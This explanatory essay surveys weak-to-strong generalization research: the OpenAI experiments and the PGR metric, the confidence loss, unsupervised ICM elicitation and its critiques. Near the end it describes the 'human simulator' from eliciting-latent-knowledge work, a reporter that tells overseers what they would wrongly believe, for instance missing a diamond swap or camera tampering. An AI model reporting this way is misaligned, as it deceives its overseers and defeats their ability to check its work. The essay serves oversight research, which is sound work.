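# Evidence that could separate optimistic and pessimistic readings of weak-to-strong elicitation

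## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what they found

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model is trained on labels from a less capable model and outperforms it. Interest in this effect comes from the difficulty of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge. Developers rely heavily on human judgements of outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a system writes a million lines of intricate code, nobody can say with confidence whether the code does what the user asked, and the judgements used in training become unreliable.

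In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked how a strong model would perform with a weaker supervisor. They had no broadly superhuman model to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large model did better than its supervisor in almost every pairing. Researchers disagree about what that implies for models that surpass people, and much of the disagreement is about where the extra skill came from.

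### Basic terms

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, most of them written by people. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts and some skill at the tasks that appear in the documents. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give.

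In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a "reward model". People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response a person would prefer.

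A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. Researchers train the probe to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true, without changing the model. If a classifier this simple succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, whether or not the model's ordinary answers reflect it.

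### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects, and turned all of them into yes-or-no tasks. In one, the input is a science question with a proposed answer, and the model has to say whether the answer is correct. The test sets held equal numbers of each class, so guessing scores 50%. For each dataset the procedure was:

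1. Split the training questions in half, and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as 72% yes, and some of them point the wrong way.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

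All three models are then scored on the same test against correct answers. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The third step trains the student to reproduce the weak supervisor's labels, but the student can outperform the supervisor only if it does this imperfectly. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that fitted the labels perfectly would inherit every flaw in them and do no better than the supervisor.

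To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

PGR does not account for how well the strong model would have done with no labels, so a high PGR can mostly reflect accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a model with 0.6 billion parameters supervise one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions. The small model scored 52.6%. The large one scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, 86.0% after training on the weak labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones. The formula above gives the student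 a PGR of 0.97, but it would have given the same model 0.78 before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 87% for the same result, so their figures can't be compared directly with PGRs.

The ceiling is also an imperfect upper limit. Burns and colleagues meant it to reflect all the information the strong model contains for answering the task correctly, but in practice it is the result of one training run on correct labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the weak labels that a separate classifier rated as reliable, the student did significantly better than the ceiling in one of eight multiple-choice settings.

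### Results

On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. PGR stayed above 20% even for very weak supervisors paired with students that had used many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging because humans would be supervising models far more capable than themselves.

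In the chess experiments, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. The task was to give the best move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Training on labels from very weak supervisors even made some large students perform worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues got better results by using a series of models of increasing size, with each labelling data for the next. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks in early trials.

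The third setting was the closest to how developers train assistants. The student served as a reward model for ChatGPT, predicting which of two responses a person had preferred. Plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models did not improve the result. Additional training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless methods improve.

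Part of the shortfall comes from students learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a similar pattern in large studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the gain.

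In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error can fall below the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. A student must therefore disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement.

### The confidence loss

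Burns and colleagues' main remedy was to reward the student for backing its own judgement. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and the usual choice is cross-entropy (CE), which is large when the model gives low probability to the target label. They replaced it with a mixture:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and w(x) is the supervisor's. The term h(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 or 0, with the cut-off set so that exactly half the questions in each batch count as yes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

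The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and h(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a question an 80% chance of yes, while the student leans towards no, so h(x) is 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so the student is trained towards no even though its supervisor favours yes. Early in training, α is still small, so the student learns what the task is mostly from the supervisor's labels.

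With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the change raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues report the 25% for this pairing, and the "about half" above as the typical result with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Students trained this way also repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors.

The loss is not a general solution. It made small students slightly worse, and its rounding step relies on knowing that half the answers are yes, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The loss also strengthens the student's existing leanings, right or wrong, so it helps only where they are more accurate than the labels. On smaller open models, EleutherAI found that the loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was too uneven to be statistically convincing.

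Later work has confirmed the basic effect and raised the scores. EleutherAI saw gains on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning earlier methods, and that nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement.

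### Drawing out a skill and teaching one

Burns and colleagues describe the role of weak labels as elicitation, which means getting a model to use or report what it can already do rather than teaching it something new. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to teach this distinction, only to indicate that the model should use it.

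A rise in test scores cannot confirm this. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent skill and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that performance may improve with more data in both cases. They propose measuring how much information training adds. Their measure takes the model's loss on each training label just before the model learns from that example, subtracts the trained model's average loss on new examples, and adds up the differences.

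Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no examples. The model starts out guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and finishes at 0.2 bits. If it reaches 0.2 bits within the first ten examples, its total loss above that final level is at most 8 bits. If it improves evenly over all 1,000, the total is about 400 bits. Eight bits is enough to identify one task among a few hundred, but too little to store much of a skill. A low total only suggests that the model already had the skill, because a model that is just learning the answer format also improves quickly at the start.

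*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. That seems like too few parameters to hold a new ability.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on what a model could practically produce before training. If a pretrained model gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts and fine-tuning makes it the usual answer, they count the change as elicitation, even though the benchmark score rises sharply. They call it creation when training makes possible behaviour that the model could not practically have produced before. The boundary depends on how many attempts are allowed, so any claim that a skill was "already there" needs to specify that number.

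Some of Burns and colleagues' measurements support elicitation. On many of the seven tasks they checked, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the models little. A probe trained with correct labels on the untouched strong model averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on the weak labels first and then trained the same kind of probe, it reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to read out of the model.

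But this is not proof, because a student can also learn something new from flawed labels if the flaws are hard to copy. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show that if each mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that treats similar inputs alike cannot reproduce the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. The student therefore tends to correct the label. To do this, it must have gained a good sense of which inputs are similar from pretraining, but it need not have learned the answers there.

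In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak labels can draw out a feature from pretrained knowledge in a simplified two-layer network. Their strong model starts with a narrow region of its representation that contains the relevant feature, and training on the weak labels finds the feature's exact direction. Because the theorem assumes this prior knowledge, it shows that elicitation could produce the effect, but not how much of GPT-4's gain came from elicitation. Elicitation probably accounts for most of that gain, with other mechanisms contributing the rest.

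If the gains came only from elicitation, the labels would identify the task, and the strong model would answer from what it had already learned. The supervisor's ignorance would then matter much less than one would expect, as long as its labels still identified the right task. The student could never go beyond what the strong model already knew, so its performance would depend on what that model had learned and how. In the 2023 language tasks, people knew the answers, and the pretraining text probably included people giving them.

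Elicitation-only gains therefore fit two opposite forecasts about superhuman models. In the first, a model that has worked out something no person knows will represent it much as it represents the answer to a science question, and flawed human labels will be enough to elicit it. In the second, the labels worked because people had already supplied the answers, and where nobody has, the same training will produce only what a person would have said. Both forecasts predict the results that Burns and colleagues obtained, so separating them requires a result on which they differ.

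## The optimistic reading: the strong model already knows and needs only to be pointed at the task

The forecast that flawed human labels will be enough, even for knowledge that no person has, comes largely from the people who ran the 2023 experiments. Two of them, Collin Burns and Jan Leike, later joined Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), who in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tried to do without outside labels altogether. Their shared argument has three premises:

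1. A capable pretrained model already represents the concepts its overseers care about. Burns and colleagues argue this for whether code follows the user's instructions, and Wen and colleagues for mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness.
2. Training therefore only has to single the concept out from everything else the model represents, and labels with many mistakes in them can do that.
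3. The right concept is salient, meaning that training picks it out readily over its rivals. This gets easier as models become more capable, because their representations improve.

If all of this holds, people can get correct answers even to questions that they label wrongly. Burns and colleagues describe salience only as something to hope for. The premise about representation is easy to accept for sentiment or school arithmetic, but it is still a prediction for facts that no person knows.

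The argument can be partly tested without correct answers. Burns and colleagues list signs that a student has learned the intended concept: it disagrees with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, it needed little change to learn the concept, and its answers are consistent with one another. The best evidence for the optimistic reading concerns disagreement and consistency.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

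Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions. A perfect student would agree with it only on those 70%. If the two agree on 80%, the student has repeated the supervisor's mistake on at least 10% of the questions. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

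Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This is surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to reproduce whatever it is trained on. In a handful of settings, students trained with the confidence loss matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had been trained on.

An optimist would explain the pattern by saying that the larger model has a firmer grasp of the task, which outweighs the errors in the labels. The pattern could also arise because one network's errors are hard for another to fit from limited data. Burns and colleagues raise this possibility and point to similar findings in research on distillation. When they built artificial supervisors with different kinds of errors, students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate. The result may therefore depend on small models making odd mistakes,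 and human mistakes could be much easier for a language model to reproduce.

Larger students were also easier to elicit. When Burns and colleagues put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor into the prompt, small students did poorly, while the largest ones matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. But the chess results showed that size doesn't help on every task.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

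If labels only single out a concept, it might be possible to do so without them. Burns argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022) that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover superhuman beliefs from a network's representations. An early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe whose answers obey simple logic, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy this logic as well as knowledge does.

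Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, adds the requirement that the labels be predictable from one another. It starts with a set of unlabelled questions and a pretrained model, and looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D), called mutual predictability, is the sum, over all examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example's label when it is shown all the other labelled examples. A label given probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1, and one given probability 0.5, a guess between two labels, contributes about −0.7. The sum is therefore high when the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the rest. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

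Without I(D), labelling every answer true would score very well, since each label would be easy to predict. Simple rules prevent this: two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and two replies can't each be better than the other.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, and the same pair of claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the two that put honesty and correct code on the same side. These two are mirror images, and the model's understanding of the word "harmless" determines the choice between them. People still supply that word and the consistency rule.

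Checking every possible labelling is out of the question for a thousand examples, so ICM searches for a good one:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, with a preference for those logically tied to examples that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the example the label that the model finds most probable when it sees all the other labelled examples.
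4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try each consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over the course of the search.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard optimization technique. The temperature T starts at 10, where the search keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, T is about 1.3 and the search keeps only 2% of such changes. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre labelling. The finished labels serve as training data or as examples in a prompt.

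### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each source of labels, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
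| Judging answers that involve common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

The comparison is with correct labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca, the comparison is with one person's judgement of each pair of replies, scored against the majority view of four people.

Two further checks by Wen and colleagues fit the idea that the information comes from the model. The model did substantially worse with labels that had the same overall accuracy as ICM's but randomly placed errors. Starting the search with labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On the same dataset, ICM fell somewhat short of correct labels with the small Llama model but roughly matched them with the large one, as one would expect if capability makes elicitation easier.

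Wen and colleagues designed a task to show that ICM can fail completely. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Llama 70B can surely tell whether a poem contains a given word, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the criterion. A handful of labels from that person would probably have been enough, which suggests a lasting role for human supervision in specifying which of many coherent concepts the person has in mind.

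The most practical test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The replies were too long to fit together in a prompt, so the team used fine-tuning instead. They split the data into parts, trained on all but one, relabelled the part they had left out, and repeated the process. They trained one reward model on the resulting labels and another on production-grade human labels, and used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The two assistants performed equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they may measure agreement with the company's existing standards more than correctness.

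Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable. ICM's average accuracy was 69% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With the same number of examples, though, ICM did slightly better than human labels on Haiku and worse on Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently gave the stronger model something useful that its own labels lacked. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the model already knows, but still expect unsupervised methods to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman.

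### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on ICM, asked which parts of that method matter. They built alternatives that use less compute and leave out the explicit search for mutual predictability. One prompts the model with randomly labelled examples. Another makes the model's own predictions consistent and trains on them. A third, called bootstrapping, puts the predictions from one round into the prompt for the next.

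On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model to within a percentage point of prompting with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, against 68% with correct ones. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, once these were consistent, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on both datasets. It did not on TruthfulQA, where Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule revealed which answers to a question had the same truth value. If four answers are all false and one is obviously false, the algorithm can infer that the other three are false too. Some of ICM's score on that dataset may therefore come from leaked labels.

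They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the published code and settings they had confirmed with ICM's developers, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca climb to about 75% and then collapse to about 46% before the search finished. Identifying the peak in order to stop there would require correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word and may have lowered some of the scores.

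This weakens the case for ICM as an algorithm, but its effect on the optimistic argument is mixed. If random labels are enough to bring out a skill, then the model already had the skill and needed very little pointing, which fits the argument. But then these datasets never tested whether a method can elicit knowledge that is hard to reach. The ceiling, set by fewer than 3,000 correct labels, was low and easy to match. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets, which were more than ten times larger, correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. They see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, for example where people's wrong beliefs are consistent and salient.

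### Does guessing an author's gender count as superhuman knowledge?

People can do all the tasks described so far. To test a skill on which models beat people, Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, from a research collection published in 2006, and asked the model which post was more likely to be the man's. Five freelance annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, got 60% right on a sample of 100. Llama with ICM's labels got 80%, the same as with correct labels. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is too little to close the 20-point gap.

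Shrivastava and colleagues then measured the same model with no examples and no training, and it scored about 75%, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. They are unsure why the figures differ, though prompt format may be part of the reason. With correct labels, the model reached about 78%. By their numbers, the model was already 15 points more accurate than the annotators before any elicitation, which could add only about 3 more. When they tried to rerun ICM on this task, the accuracy of its labels peaked at 65% and then drifted down to 60%.

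The criticism therefore weakens most of the evidence that the superhuman skill needed special elicitation, but not the evidence for the skill itself. The result also gives little support to weak human supervision as a way to elicit ability, and this was the one task where people were clearly worse than the model. Wen and colleagues prompted the model with 48 examples labelled by the annotators, whose labels were right only 53.8% of the time, and this did not bring out its full ability.

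Whether the skill lies beyond human knowledge depends on whether that means human judgement or recorded facts. No annotator could do the task at 80%, and it is unlikely that people had written out judgements of this quality for a model to copy. But the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer to every question came from a person. Text on the web often appears next to a name or a profile, so pretraining could have supplied a vast number of examples of how men and women write. The model may even have seen some of these posts, but nobody outside Meta can inspect Llama's training text to check. The model's advantage over the annotators was probably a better summary of recorded facts. That is useful evidence that the errors of human judges don't limit a model, but much weaker evidence about facts that nobody has recorded.

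### What the theory adds

Mathematical models of weak-to-strong training let us specify exactly what must be true for elicitation to work. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a language model as a mixture of "concepts", each a different way of answering. Given some examples, the model infers which concept they came from and answers accordingly. In their illustration, the concept is talking like a pirate, and a weak model answers a question about a film in convincing pirate style but names the wrong actor. Ideally, the strong model trained on that answer would adopt the style but name the actor from its own knowledge.

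Plain fine-tuning can't separate the two. Write w for the supervisor's squared bias, s for the untouched student's, and η for how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's expected error is at least

[1/(1+η)]² · w + [η/(1+η)]² · s

plus a term that is never negative. With η at 0 the student inherits the supervisor's whole error, and with a very large η it never learns the new style. If w and s are both 1, the best compromise is η = 1, and the error is still at least 0.5.

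The proposed alternative, refinement, puts weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, has the model answer the questions afresh, and fine-tunes it on the new answers. The weight on wrong concepts then shrinks like exp(−nρ), where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ is smaller for worse supervisors. For a biased supervisor, ρ depends on the square of the overlap between its labels and the right concept, so halving the overlap requires four times as many examples for the same reduction. This theorem formalizes the optimistic claim about labels, that a poor supervisor makes elicitation slower but doesn't lower the final quality.

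In experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the student and a Llama 2 model as the supervisor, refinement scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for pirate style. Training through an intermediate model scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style. A stand-in for the confidence loss scored 7.9 for content and 2.4 for style, so the student kept its knowledge but learned little of the task.

The theorem assumes that the right concept is already in the mixture and that the supervisor's errors do not resemble any rival concept. The second assumption excludes the case that worries pessimists most, in which one of the concepts is "what this supervisor would say". The weak labels would fit that concept perfectly and the truth less well, so adding examples would only make the model more certain of the wrong concept.

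Even without such a rival, the result is fragile. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a more general version of the model, fine-tuning on weak labels and refinement both leave an error that no amount of data removes. The strong model treats the weak labels as correct, so its inference about the concept stays slightly wrong. The paper constructs a procedure that reaches the target, but warns that it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

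The proof by Awano and Suzuki also depends on what the strong model starts with. Pretraining has already narrowed the search for the feature to a small region, so the number of training steps depends on the size of that region rather than that of the whole input. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a region of 128, most of the relevant neurons that started out well placed learned the feature within 10,000 steps. Ordinary supervised training without these advantages had not converged after 20 million. But the strong model's guaranteed accuracy on the feature is no better than the weak model's. It surpasses the weak model only in that it learns the task while keeping its other skills. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of how elicitation can take few training steps than of how a strong model overtakes its weak supervisor.

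*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that ICM and several related methods that use no labels all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model. This set can differ from the one you get by choosing the most probable answer to each question separately. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 35% put mustard on burgers but split between ketchup and other sauces for their fries. Mustard is the better guess for burgers alone, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

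They also report some preliminary evidence for the approach. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, when instructed, wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged them one by one. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted each other, even though the small model could hardly have followed the mathematics.

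In this account the supervision comes from pretraining, and Qiu and colleagues derive a guarantee that shows how much depends on it. If b is the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers using the pretrained model's probabilities, and N is the number of questions with known answers, then with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4b + 2 log₂e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees at least 80% accuracy if the correct answers take 100 bits to encode, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The bound is worst-case, so real accuracy may be much higher. It applies to training that uses some correct labels, and it is a conjecture that coherence alone would do as well. The guarantee is stronger when the pretrained model already assigns high probability to the correct answers. Pretraining text comes mostly from people, so correct answers that nobody has ever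 written down could take a great many bits to encode, even for a model able to work them out.

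## The pessimistic reading: the experiments recover what people had already written down

The 2023 language tasks could not show whether correct answers are harder to elicit when nobody has ever written them down. Burns and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, in two parts:

- **Pretraining leakage:** the strong model has already read text in which people show the skill that the experiment elicits.
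- **Imitation saliency:** future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so training on human labels may pick out "what a person would say" instead of the truth.

Leakage and imitation saliency could each occur without the other. Leakage would explain why the experiments went well even if the method would not work on superhuman models. Imitation saliency is a reason the same training could go badly once the supervisors are human.

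### Pretraining leakage

Leakage can occur even if the model hasn't seen the test questions. Burns and colleagues give the example of SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Similar questions very probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining text, for instance on forums. A model trained on thousands of exchanges in which someone answers a science question correctly will treat a correct answer as a likely continuation. The weak labels then only have to prompt the model to produce that kind of text.

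Human writing cannot contain demonstrations of superhuman skills, so a model would have to acquire them some other way, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that skills acquired that way would be harder to elicit. According to a forum post from November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, if weak labels work by moving the student towards the closest thing in its pretraining text, the student can at best roughly match the best performance in that text, which in many fields is top human performance. The student should also fail in situations unlike any that the text covers.

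Five correct examples in a prompt could rival fine-tuning, which suggests that the answers were easy to elicit. This result held only for the largest models, and at most sizes prompting worked badly with or without examples. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that resemble the text the model was trained to predict.

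Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. All the models in the series had the same pretraining data, so the weak supervisors were trained on the same forum answers as the strong students and still scored lower. The labels mattered too, since five examples with the weak supervisor's labels worked less well than five correct ones. A pessimist can accept both points, because a model that gets more out of human writing is still drawing on it.

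The results were poorest on chat preferences, where leakage was probably smaller, since people presumably don't often publish verdicts on which of two chatbot replies is better. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training on conversation text, which improved these results, may have involved a similar kind of leakage, because people or stronger models could have written the replies. But preferences also differ from science questions in other ways, such as how much people disagree about them, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the two settings as an open question.

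In later work, Wen and colleagues had AI agents develop new training methods, and took care that a model could not solve the test questions just by memorizing pretraining text. The agents still recovered nearly all of the gap on chat preferences. This rules out the simplest kind of leakage, in which students recall particular answers, but people could still have demonstrated the skill itself in the pretraining text.

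One of the agents' methods also relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training. It carried over from chat preferences to mathematics but failed on code, where those initial answers were much weaker. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a different method gained only half a point because the pretrained model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely. Even so, both results fit the view that these methods amplify what a model already shows readily.

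### The human simulator

The worry about imitation is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. A predictor in the system takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

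Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

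Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has computed and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

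| Situation | Truth | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| A theft of a kind that people predictably overlook | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A swap that nobody could detect | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, the reporters give identical answers and have identical loss, so training on the labels doesn't favor the translator. Cases like the third favor the simulator, because it matches the mistaken label and the translator doesn't. Developers need a truthful answer in the fourth case, but they have no correct label for it.

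A few predictable mistakes can outweigh a strong initial bias towards the truth. Suppose each reporter gives 90% probability to its top answer, and 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong in ways that the simulator predicts. Both reporters predict the other 970 equally well. On each of the 30, the simulator gives the label a probability of 90% and the translator gives it 10%, so a learner that compares them by the rules of probability multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by 9. After all 30, the odds have grown by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁸. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

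Better labels help less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person understands. If AI assistants improve people's understanding, the reporter can simulate a person with those assistants. Each improvement lets people label more cases correctly, but the most capable systems may still know things that the labelers don't.

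Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the direct translator or the simulator. They find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if there is one plausible way for it to fail.

### What a proof can establish

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into two theorems. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable, and they study training in which an evaluator rewards the answers it believes to be true. Their "evaluation simulator" is a generalized human simulator that answers with the evaluator's best guess.

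1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn how they arise, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that it is indifferent between all models that do perfectly in training.

One of their examples is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model could have learned to detect errors in general or only the errors this engineer would notice. The difference appears only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

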